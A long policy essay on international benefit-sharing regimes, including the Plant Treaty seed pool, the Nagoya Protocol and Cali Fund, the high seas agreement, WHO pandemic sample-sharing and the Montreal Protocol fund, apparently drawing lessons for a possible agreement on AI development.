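The exemption for open varieties has a more lasting effect. Most new varieties in developed countries have plant variety protection, a form of intellectual property that gives a breeder control over seed sales but lets rivals breed from the variety. The contract treats these varieties as open, so their sellers owe nothing. Srinivasan points out that only a few countries, including the United States, Australia and Japan, grant patents on plant varieties. A company could therefore owe money on a variety it patents in Australia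 but nothing on the same variety in a country where it has only plant variety protection.

Closing this gap would raise more money, but much of it would come from the countries the fund is supposed to help. Moeller and Stannard calculated that charging 1.1% on patented varieties and 0.5% on all other commercial varieties that contain pool material would raise at most about $43 million a year, almost 80% of it from developing countries. Public breeding institutes there are among the heaviest users of the pool, and they usually release their varieties for anyone to multiply and sell. Some of the samples they use may have originally come from developing countries.

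Companies that want patents can avoid the contract by using private collections, gene banks outside the pool, suppliers in non-member countries, or samples they acquired before the contract existed. Industry representatives told Moeller and Stannard that such companies commonly avoid pool material or keep it in a separate breeding programme. This matters most for maize, because patented maize was by far the largest potential source of payments. Breeders can also use a plant's genes without ordering a sample by working from digital sequence information, which is genetic sequence data held in databases.

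Even when a company does use the pool, the contract mostly relies on the company to track the material through years of crossing, calculate what it owes and send the money. Voluntary payments face a different problem. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Executive summary of the compilation of lessons learned* (2023) notes that few companies will pay if their competitors do not have to.

Seed companies also object in principle to being the only ones charged. In the interviews, many accepted some responsibility for conserving crop diversity but said that farmers, food traders and consumers benefited from it too. They were willing to contribute if the others did. The complaint is fair, but nobody has worked out how to collect from the others, so in practice it supports leaving governments to pay.

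### Twelve years of reform talks

Members set up a working group in September 2013 to increase user payments. Its most promising idea was a subscription, under which breeders would pay yearly for access to the pool. The fund would not have to wait for a product, and nobody would need to prove which sample had gone into which variety. A subscription might also cover sequence data, since the payment would not depend on ordering seeds. But it suits companies better than public institutes and charities, which use the pool without earning much from it.

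Switzerland then proposed opening the pool to all plant genetic resources for food and agriculture. Developed countries argued that a bigger pool would attract more paying users. The 2014 estimates gave this argument some support, since adding just soybeans and cotton would have raised the potential income from patented varieties by 83%. Vegetable breeders, who earn higher margins than most of the seed industry, were also eager for more of their crops to be included. But under the proposal, developing countries would have supplied more material to an industry that had paid almost nothing for what it already had.

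By 2019 negotiators had a tentative compromise under which the pool would include all such material in members' public collections, except for a limited number of native species. The talks collapsed that November, largely over payments for sequence data, and members revived them in 2022. At the working group's last meeting in July 2025, its co-chair Michael Ryan said they had been "running a marathon, and the stadium is now coming into view", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

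The treaty's Governing Body, which includes every member, met in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025. Members still disagreed widely, and some of their proposed payment rates differed by a factor of ten. On the last evening, the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, offered a compromise.

| Dispute | Most developing countries | Many developed countries | Chair's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Subscription only | Subscription, or payment for individual samples | Both options, with rates to be set at the next session |
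| Crops | Each state decides what to add | A much wider pool | Finalise an expansion at the next session |
| Sequence data | Compulsory payments under the contract | Voluntary payments at most | An advisory group to study it |

India opposed the proposal on behalf of Asian developing countries, Latin America and the Near East, and Uganda opposed it on behalf of Africa. The United States, Canada, Switzerland, Norway, South Korea and several EU countries supported it. The Governing Body decides by consensus, so the opposition stopped the proposal.

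The opponents objected to the procedure as well as the terms. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), an account for the campaign group Third World Network, reports that the revised contract officially appeared online only an hour before the final session. The working group's draft had contained nearly 146 pairs of brackets, which mark text that members have not agreed on. The chair's version had 42, and many delegations had not taken part in the talks that removed the rest.

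Under these terms, developing countries would also have accepted the new contract in Lima and waited until 2027 to learn what users would pay. The same order of events had already disappointed them. The Group of 77 had said on the opening day that it would consider a longer crop list only as part of a package that effectively increased the fund's money and brought sequence data into the contract. Given the payment record, this was a reasonable condition.

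The meeting then failed to agree even on how to postpone the decision. Many developing countries wanted to "take note" of the text and reopen it in 2027. The United States first said it had no mandate to continue unless members adopted the contract, but later accepted taking note. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel blame Norway and Switzerland, which they say held out for approval when almost everyone else was ready to wait. Tsioumani and colleagues, whose coverage was partly funded by the treaty's secretariat and the Swiss agriculture office, describe a less settled debate, with several competing proposals still under discussion when Kopše ended it. They doubt that another week would have produced agreement, which seems right given how far apart members were on rates and sequence data.

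The meeting's report records only that the chair made a proposal. The 2006 contract therefore still applies, and the Governing Body next meets in 2027. Members in Lima also failed to agree on a fundraising target for the Benefit-sharing Fund. At the request of the United States, they deleted a sentence noting that the private sector had made no voluntary contributions to the fund in 2024–2025.

### Whether money or seeds brought states in

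Joining the Plant Treaty required states to give up much less than a limit on AI development would. Members could keep breeding and selling all their crops, but they gave up the power to refuse breeders access to listed crops in their public collections or to bargain over the price of each sample. That power was worth little where breeders could find similar material elsewhere. Some members kept part of it even after joining. Moeller and Stannard found in 2014 that not all members had made their collections available.

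User payments are unlikely to explain the recent growth in membership. Bahrain, Barbados, Colombia and South Africa were the newest members at the Lima meeting, when it was already clear that users had paid little. Grants may have been a modest incentive. By 2022 the fund had invested $26 million in 67 developing countries, an average of less than $400,000 each, but almost all of it came from donors.

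Nnadozie, writing after Lima, argues that the better test of the treaty is how well the pool works. The pool offers about 2.6 million samples, more than twice as many as in 2013, and the treaty describes easier access as a benefit. Countries with active breeding programmes probably joined more for access than for money. Developed countries sought access for their seed industries from the beginning.

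Access is a weak reason to join if outsiders can get it too. Nnadozie says the pool serves users in 190 countries, which means at least 35 of those countries are not members. But members vote on the contract's terms, and a country might value that vote even if its breeders could already get seeds without joining.

The promise of money may have mattered more in 2001, when countries with rich crop diversity were deciding whether a shared pool was fair. The treaty still grew after the promise failed, but the failure made members less willing to give more. Tsioumani and colleagues conclude that the lack of user payments damaged developing countries' trust as well as the fund's budget. In Lima, those countries held back the crops they had not yet put into the pool, which were their main remaining leverage.

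## Wild species and gene sequence data: from contracts to a voluntary fund

The Plant Treaty's pool covers a limited list of crops. Most other plants, animals and microbes come under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Before then, many governments treated genetic material as a common heritage. A botanist could take a plant from Madagascar, and a company could patent a drug made from it without owing Madagascar anything. The Convention gave each country control over access to its own genetic resources, the opposite of what Pardo had proposed for the seabed.

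### The exchange of 1992

Countries rich in wild species agreed to protect them and to give foreign researchers and companies easier access to them. In return, users would share their research results and commercial profits with the country that supplied the material, and developed countries would help pay for conservation. The Convention states that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries provide the promised money and technology.

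The Convention's burdens were mild. Most of the conservation duties, such as creating protected areas, apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". Members need only try to make access easier, and the Convention gave them a legal basis for refusing it. For a biodiverse country, F in the joining condition was therefore low, and perhaps negative. The Convention now has 196 members, but that is weak evidence that the promise of revenue led to any conservation.

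Both sides have fallen short. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), an account of the members' October 2026 conference in Yerevan, reports that developed countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Members warned at the conference that they would miss their 2030 conservation goals unless they acted much faster. Lack of money is probably one reason for the slow progress, but the duties are so loose that a government could also neglect them for purely domestic reasons.

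The United States, the most important user state, never joined. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign in 1992, partly because of concerns about patents and open-ended financial commitments. President Clinton signed a year later, but the Senate has never voted on ratification.

### Permission case by case

A country could hardly enforce its terms once a sample had left its territory. Members adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 to try to solve this, and it entered into force in 2014.

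Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a plant from Madagascar. The company must first tell Madagascar's government what it plans to do and get its consent. It may also need consent from a local community with rights over the plant. The company and the provider then negotiate a contract covering payments, later uses and transfers to third parties. Madagascar issues a permit and registers it in an international database, which produces a certificate of compliance. The company must be able to show French authorities that it obtained the plant legally, and they can check when it receives a research grant or finishes developing a product.

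The Protocol's main addition was checks by the user's own government, which exist only in countries that have joined. By 2025 it had more than 140 members, but the United States, Canada, Australia and Russia had not joined. Japan did not join until 2017. An American company collecting plants in Madagascar still has to obey Malagasy law, but no American agency has a duty under the Protocol to check whether it did.

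India's government counted about 6,300 certificates worldwide in November 2025. Only 34 countries had issued any, and India had issued more than half of the total. A certificate proves that someone received permission, often for research that will never earn money, so the count is a poor guide to revenue.

### What the contracts earned

The best-known contract predates the Convention. In 1991 the American drug company Merck agreed to pay Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit, about $1 million over two years, and to supply laboratory equipment. INBio would provide extracts from plants, insects and microbes, and would pass 10% of that payment and half of any royalties to the government for conservation. Many people saw the deal as a model of how income from forests could fund their protection.

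Merck paid the advance, which provided about $100,000 for conservation. It renewed the contract but stopped in 1999 without marketing a drug from INBio's samples, so there were no royalties to divide. In 2015 INBio, by then short of money, handed its collections to the state.

The economists David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid had explained in 1996 that most such searches would bring in little because species can substitute for one another. Suppose a company wants one drug worth $500 million and can test 250,000 plant species, each with a 1 in 250,000 chance of containing a suitable compound. A species adds value only if it contains a suitable compound and no other species does. The chance of that is about 1 in 680,000, so access to the species is worth roughly $740, before testing costs. If suitable compounds were ten times as common, the company would almost certainly find one elsewhere,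 and the species would be worth less than a dollar. If they were ten times as rare, it would be worth about $180.

With more detailed assumptions, the three economists valued the richest land they considered, in western Ecuador, at no more than about $20 a hectare. Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that companies use information to decide where to search, and that good information could raise the value of the best sites to around $9,000 a hectare. Their argument helps a country with well-studied forests but does little for one whose species nobody has examined.

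Payments have arrived more reliably where the plant itself is the product, because nobody has to prove that a gene from it ended up in a medicine twenty years later. Since 2019, South African processors of rooibos tea have owed 1.5% of the price they pay farmers to the Khoi and San peoples, whose knowledge of the plant the industry used. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (about $700,000).

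The permit system also hinders scientific research. K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues complained in *When the cure kills* (2018), a *Science* article with 172 co-signatories, that governments had applied rules meant for commercial prospectors to biologists who merely describe species. Museums had become reluctant to lend specimens across borders. The complaint is credible, particularly for researchers in biodiverse countries who need permits to study their own wildlife, but the harm is hard to measure because nobody records the projects that scientists gave up or never started.

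Defenders of the system reply that it shouldn't be judged by royalties. The Protocol also counts training, joint research, shared publications and laboratory equipment as benefits. A country can receive these while the research is under way, even if no one ever sells a drug, so p in the joining condition is much higher for them than for a royalty. INBio's staff learned to collect and classify species, and they kept those skills after the Merck contract ended. Many governments also value the right to refuse access, after decades in which foreigners patented uses of their plants without asking.

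This is a good reason for a biodiverse country to belong, but a less convincing defence of the original exchange, because training a few scientists does not pay for a national park, and a country earns nothing from its right to refuse when companies can find what they need elsewhere.

### Using the gene without the sample

Companies increasingly don't need a physical sample of a species to use its genes. Once a laboratory has sequenced a gene and posted the sequence online, a company on another continent can download it, order a synthetic copy of the gene and put it into yeast to make the same protein. Many national access laws don't cover this, because they apply only to physical material. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* notes that much of this digital sequence information is held in online databases with few rules on access.

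Biodiverse countries saw this as a loophole that would make the Nagoya Protocol worthless. Many developed countries answered that data are not "genetic resources" under the treaty. Even if they were, separate contracts would often be unworkable. For example, an engineer might design an enzyme by comparing 10,000 sequences from 60 countries, none of which contributed an identifiable part of the result.

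In December 2022 the CBD's members agreed to create a collective system for sharing the benefits. Switzer and colleagues list the criteria the members set for a solution, including that it produce more benefits than costs, not hinder research and remain consistent with open access to data. Open access protected scientists everywhere, including those in poor countries. It also removed the most obvious way to make companies pay, which is to deny access to those that don't. A company that contributes nothing can keep downloading sequences, so access to them is not an excludable benefit.

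### The Cali Fund

Members set up the CBD's Cali Fund at their next conference, in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, and it began operating in February 2025. The fund is meant to receive contributions from large companies in sectors that depend heavily on sequence data. The CBD secretariat lists these sectors as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment and related information services, including artificial intelligence. Universities, public databases and companies that do not rely on sequence data are exempt.

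According to UNDP's *2025 annual narrative progress report* (2026), a company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested contribution is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in sales and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. A seed company with $60 million in sales and $1 million in profit would pay $10,000 or $60,000. Paying on revenue is cheaper for any company whose profit exceeds 10% of its sales.

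The fund's main advance over the Plant Treaty's contract is that nobody has to work out which sequence went into which product. Payment, however, is voluntary. The conference's decisions address governments, and IISD (2024) noted that this one had non-binding elements and only an indicative basis for contributions. African governments had earlier pressed for a compulsory 1% levy on retail sales of products made from biological resources, but the decision instead invites each country to encourage payment through its own laws or policies.

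By 20 October 2026 the fund had received $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) names all three contributors: the British companies Prozomix ($5,000) and TierraViva AI ($1,000), and E-BIOM of Belgium ($1,085). Two more companies had pledged a total of $3,571. Raising the $1 billion a year mentioned in planning documents would require contributions of 0.1% of sales from companies with combined annual sales of $1 trillion.

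The largest payment, $5,000, matches the suggested rate for a company with $5 million in sales or $500,000 in profit, a tenth of the thresholds. So the companies the fund was designed for have probably paid nothing. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, was the first to pledge, but it had not yet paid when TierraViva's $1,000 arrived, according to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. Ginkgo was still not among the three contributors in October 2026.

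The most persuasive reason companies give for holding back is competition, which also discouraged voluntary payments under the Plant Treaty. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its rivals do not. Companies also want safeguards on how recipients spend the money, and assurance that a country with its own access law won't charge them a second time.

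The drug industry's objections go further. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature*, report that its international federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. The second objection may have merit, because 0.1% of total revenue is a crude measure of how much a company gains from sequences. A more exact measure would require the tracing that the fund was designed to avoid.

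That argument reopened in Yerevan. In a letter titled *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 president asked ministers whether companies should be able to pay only on products that use sequence data. If such products brought in $500 million of the drug company's $10 billion, its contribution would fall from $10 million to $500,000. The company would also decide, at least at first, which products counted.

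The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and referred the product-based option to a working group, which would report to the next conference in 2028. It also supported issuing annual certificates to companies that contribute. A certificate could give contributors an advantage over other companies, such as legal protection against further claims, but only if national governments recognise it. The draft asked governments to explain what they would need in order to do so.

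In a draft statement of June 2026, the Friends of the Cali Fund (2026), a group of supportive governments, pledged to promote the fund's effective implementation. Governments also helped pay to set it up. But Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP in October that no country had, or was discussing, a law giving companies an incentive to contribute.

Potential recipients cannot yet count on any money from the fund. Under the president's draft, the fund could not pay anything out before the 2028 conference unless it had collected $150 million, about 21,000 times what it held. Half of any payout would go to developing countries and countries in transition to a market economy, divided mostly according to an index of their biodiversity. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

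An index also avoids a problem with tracing data to its geographic origin. Makowska and Curran (2026) calculated that dividing the money by origin would send nearly half of it to wealthy research economies and only 6.4% to African states. A formula that rewarded countries for supplying sequences would therefore give money to many of the countries expected to pay into the fund.

### Payment without profit on the high seas

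No country can sell access to a microbe from the open ocean, because no country owns it. The Agreement on Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction, adopted in June 2023, covers genetic resources, and their sequence data, from the high seas and the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Researchers do not need permission or a contract to collect samples, but they must give notice beforehand and later report where they deposited the samples.

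The agreement requires developed members to pay into a special fund every year, whether or not their companies have earned anything from marine genes. Each owes half as much as its assessed contribution to the agreement's budget. Suppose that budget is $10 million. A developed country assessed at 8% would pay $800,000 towards the budget and another $400,000 into the fund. If developed members together covered 60% of the budget, the fund would receive $3 million a year.

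Under a Nagoya contract, someone has to trace a resource from its country of origin to a specific product. Brazil simplified this in 2015 with a standard charge, normally 1% of a product's net revenue, but the seller still has to know that the product came from Brazilian biodiversity. Contributions to the Cali Fund depend only on a company's sector and accounts. The high seas agreement requires neither kind of information, because it bases a government's payment on its budget assessment.

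This makes the money far more predictable, and a government that has ratified is legally obliged to pay it. It also turns user payments into something close to compulsory aid, because taxpayers in a country with no marine biotechnology pay on the same basis as those in a country that dominates the industry. The sums depend on the treaty body's running costs rather than the value of what companies find, so a billion-dollar drug would not increase them.

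The agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026, and its members must hold their first conference within a year. Contributions depend on the budget the conference adopts. China and Japan have joined, but China considers itself a developing country and so would not expect to owe the extra payment. The United States signed in 2023 but has not ratified the agreement.

The agreement lets the conference later replace the fixed contribution with milestone payments, a percentage of sales or a fee based on each member's overall activity. If consensus fails, the change needs a three-quarters vote. A member can delay applying the new terms to itself for up to four years. A percentage of sales could raise much more if marine genes prove valuable, but governments would again have to work out which products contained them.

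## Virus samples: vaccine shares in exchange for access

A company making a vaccine for an influenza pandemic needs samples of the strain that is spreading, because the vaccine must closely match it. At first only a few countries may have samples, so they can ask for something in return for sharing them. Countries with wild plants have less bargaining power, because a drug company that cannot get one plant can usually test another.

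In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a bird flu strain that occasionally infects people and often kills them. The strain had hit the country hard, and governments feared that it would begin to spread easily between people. For about fifty years, laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) had collected flu viruses from around the world, tracked how they changed and supplied them to vaccine makers. Countries that sent samples had no claim to any of the resulting vaccine.

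### Indonesia's refusal

Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples in late 2006. It was reportedly reacting to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given the WHO (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). The WHO acknowledged that some users had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that companies received the viruses free and turned them into products that the supplying countries could not afford.

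Other governments could not comfortably wait for Indonesia to change its mind, because without its viruses the WHO's laboratories could not track H5N1's evolution as well and vaccine makers risked preparing for an outdated strain. Elbe argues in *Haggling over viruses* that treating the virus as a security threat worsened the dispute, because governments rushed to stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs that the world could not produce fast enough. That rush made Indonesia's samples more valuable but reduced its chances of getting any of the vaccine.

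In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine production and a stockpile, but Indonesia still refused to share virus samples without changes to the system. In May the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, asked the organization to create an international stockpile of H5N1 vaccine and to draft new terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, although the main dispute continued.

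Indonesia based its legal case on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives each country control over its own genetic resources. Fidler objects that the Convention was meant to protect species that countries had conserved, whereas everyone wanted to eradicate this virus. The United States argued that the WHO's new health regulations, which took effect in June 2007, required countries to share samples without conditions. The regulations oblige countries to provide public health information but do not expressly require them to share samples. Indonesia did not have to win the legal argument, because other countries could hardly collect samples on its territory without its permission.

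Countries lose this kind of bargaining power as a virus spreads. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, affected countries shared samples without asking for vaccine in return. Fidler (2010), in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, found that Indonesia was still the only country to have refused to share. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that Brazil's access laws held up transfers of samples during the 2016 Zika outbreak, but that American researchers no longer needed Brazil's permission once the virus reached Puerto Rico.

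If only one country has a virus and there is an 80% chance that it will refuse to share samples, researchers have a 20% chance of getting one. If ten countries have the virus and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the researchers' chance rises to about 89%.

### How the influenza framework works

After four years of difficult talks, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu or other diseases. The framework is not a treaty, although the supply contracts under it are legally binding. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2024) describes how the exchange works:

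1. Countries send their viruses to a laboratory network that the WHO coordinates. The laboratories study them and prepare candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers can use as a starting point.
2. Companies that make flu vaccines, antiviral drugs or diagnostic tests and use the network pay the WHO a yearly contribution. The framework set the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies owe about $28 million a year between them.
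3. A company that receives virus material from the network signs a supply contract with the WHO. Vaccine makers choose at least two commitments from a list. They can, for example, donate about 10% of their pandemic vaccine, reserve about 10% for the WHO to buy at an affordable price, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%.
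4. When a pandemic begins, companies deliver the promised share as they produce it, and the WHO passes it to countries that would otherwise have to wait.

Universities and biotechnology companies that receive viruses also sign contracts, but WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* puts them in a separate category from manufacturers. The contracts cover physical material, so a company working only from published sequence data can avoid signing one.

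The framework has collected far more from users than the Plant Treaty or the Cali Fund. By its fifteenth anniversary in 2026, it had received $350 million and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. Flu companies pay $28 million a year, so in about eleven days they pay as much as users of the Plant Treaty's seed pool paid from 2018 to May 2025. The payments are small compared with the billions of dollars that companies earn from flu vaccines, and they can be calculated without tracing a virus to a product. However, the annual total was still $28 million in 2024, when inflation had already reduced its purchasing power by more than a quarter.

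The number of contracts has also grown. Access Accelerated's *NCD Resource Library* counts 11 with vaccine and antiviral manufacturers by June 2017, and estimates that they secured about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available in 2009, presumably to the WHO. By 2026 the WHO had signed more than 100 contracts with users of all kinds. These contracts promise about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

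The WHO gives the vaccine promise as a percentage because nobody knows how many doses factories will be able to make. If they produced 4 billion in the first year, 11% would be 440 million, enough for one dose each for about 5% of the world's population, or two doses each for half as many people.

These vaccine promises remain untested because the last influenza pandemic, in 2009, came before the framework. COVID-19 did not activate the contracts because it is a coronavirus disease. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the framework the only functioning access and benefit-sharing system for public health. The yearly payments support that claim, but the vaccine promises, which are more valuable, have so far cost the companies very little.

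### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

COVID-19 led governments to try a similar bargain for other diseases. In May 2025 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which sets a target for each participating manufacturer to provide the WHO with 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests it makes during a pandemic. According to the Lowy Institute's *world health assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production and sell the WHO the rest of their promised share at affordable prices.

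One of developing countries' main requests was a fixed percentage for each manufacturer, according to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). But governments left the rules for sharing pathogens and the terms for companies' participation to an annex they had not yet written. Countries cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until they finish the annex, and the Agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, so no state is bound by the 20% target.

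Many developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before they receive samples or data. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025. The Africa Group proposed that countries or regional centres keep control of pathogens and their data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO to get access. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia defended such terms in September 2026 on behalf of an alliance of developing countries, saying it saw "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

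The European Union's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach". The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. It warns that full obligations for everyone from the earliest stages of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system. Cullinan says the EU opposes the standard contracts, but Buder notes that the EU's own proposal includes legally binding ones. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about who must sign and how early.

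Drug companies want quick access to pathogens and protection for their patents, and they want technology transfer to be voluntary. In 2022 their international federation offered to reserve part of future production for poorer countries, but asked governments to help with funding and keep trade open. The federation's head, David Reddy, called the 2025 text "a starting point" (Dawn, 2025).

The United States took no part in the final talks because President Trump had decided to leave the WHO. The Agreement will not bind the United States, according to BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government would not have committed to letting the promised vaccine leave the country.

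In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year and required them to produce legally binding contracts as well. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress on access and benefits. Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March, and hope to finish by May 2027. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that they have also discussed excluding influenza viruses from the annex.

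James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, doubts that control of samples provides reliable bargaining power. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) points out that manufacturers may find another source, and that it may be impractical to prove which sample or sequence they used. He would enforce their obligations when they seek approval for their products and sell them. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan defended controlling access at the November talks, arguing that a sequence being available somewhere does not guarantee timely and lawful access.

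Pakistan's argument is strongest in the first weeks of an outbreak, when delay matters most and few countries have the virus. Love's proposal would avoid the tracing problem, but it would mostly empower governments with large markets. A poor country that refused to approve a vaccine during a pandemic would mainly hurt its own people, and a rich country would have little reason to delay its own supply to secure doses for others.

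### When every country wants the vaccine at once

Rich countries had made no binding promise to share vaccine before the 2009 pandemic, and their advance orders took almost everything companies could make. According to Fidler, the United States pledged in September to donate 10% of its purchases, then announced in October that at-risk Americans would come first because production had fallen short. Australia told its manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. Canada chose a Canadian supplier because it feared other governments would restrict exports. Rich countries agreed to donate only after they learned that adults needed one dose instead of two and that the virus was mild.

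COVID-19 created a much more severe shortage. COVAX, the international programme to supply vaccines to poorer countries, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. The vaccine alliance Gavi's August 2020 agreement with the company included money up front to expand production. But when infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports, and the Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022. Rich countries' early purchases and manufacturing delays also contributed to the shortfall.

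The European Union introduced export controls in January 2021, and Italy used them in March to block 250,000 vaccine doses that Australia had contracted to buy. A contract therefore did not guarantee delivery, even to a wealthy country.

India's export ban prevented a company from keeping its promise to supply COVAX with vaccine, but the government itself had not promised COVAX a share. The WHO's supply contracts have the same weakness, because the government that controls the factory's exports is not a party to them. International trade rules let governments restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods, and the Pandemic Agreement gives the WHO no power to overrule those restrictions. The WHO might later win compensation from a manufacturer, but only if the contract did not excuse a failure caused by an export ban.

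Signing contracts beforehand still helps, because it reserves doses for the WHO before rich countries can order the entire supply. It can also keep the delay for countries that share fairly short. Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a week and its home country wants 100 million. If the home country takes everything first, other countries wait ten weeks. If the factory sends the WHO 10% of each week's doses, other countries receive a million doses in the first week, and the home country has its 100 million after about eleven weeks. With a 20% share, the home country waits twelve and a half weeks.

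A government might accept that delay in a mild pandemic. In a severe one, it could expect many of its citizens to die during the extra weeks, and voters would know that the missing doses had gone to other countries. Fidler predicted in 2010 that rich countries would value their freedom of action more in a severe pandemic than in a mild one. Their behaviour during COVID-19 bore this out, although he had been too pessimistic about the chances of an influenza agreement, which governments reached in 2011.

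Contracts with factories in many countries would reduce the damage from any one export ban, but a severe pandemic could lead several governments to impose bans at once. Developing countries would have more protection if they could make the vaccine themselves, which is why technology transfer was so contentious in the Pandemic Agreement talks. The framework's yearly payments avoid the problem of export bans because companies make these payments between pandemics, when governments have no shortage at home to justify blocking them.

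## Payments for restraint: ozone, nuclear technology and Ecuador's oil

In 1990, governments agreed to pay developing countries to convert or close chemical factories, which costs a country much more than sending a virus sample to a laboratory. The money comes from a fund under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

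### How China and India came to join the ozone treaty

The original Montreal Protocol offered developing countries ten extra years to meet its targets and a vague promise of help with technology. China and India refused to join on those terms. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that both wanted industrialised countries to pay the full extra cost of switching to other chemicals.

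Developing countries had a strong moral case, since developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people and used 88% of its CFCs. They also had bargaining power, because rich countries could not protect the ozone layer by themselves. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Projected growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil was enough to double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the treaty.

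Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in London in June 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists China and India among the non-members present. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more as other countries joined, so its size depended partly on which countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. According to the *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 17 countries joined in the year after the London meeting.

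### What the fund pays for, and on what proof

Developed countries finance the fund on a scale based on their UN contributions, with no country paying more than 22%. According to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, the fund pays incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of meeting the treaty's limits. These can include new machinery, patents, training and the early retirement of factory equipment.

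Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million to convert, and a company from a rich country owns 20% of it. The fund would pay at most $800,000, because it does not cover the foreign owner's share. It would pay no extra reward for joining, so the money is a side payment in the strict sense.

A country usually agrees on a multi-year plan with the fund's executive committee, where developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats. The plan limits the country's consumption of the chemical each year. The fund pays in instalments while the country converts, so neither side has to trust the other for very long. In plans to end the use of HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, the committee holds back 10% of the money for the refrigerator repair trade until the final year.

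Governments report their own consumption, and the fund pays for checks on the figures. Atmospheric measurements provide another check and sometimes reveal a problem. According to the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 members' meeting, the air still contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and by-product of making refrigerants, than national reports imply.

By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, an average of about $30 million per country over 35 years. The treaty required developing countries to stop using CFCs by 2010, and members have phased out 99.5% of all ozone-depleting substances.

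### Money, the trade ban and cheap substitutes

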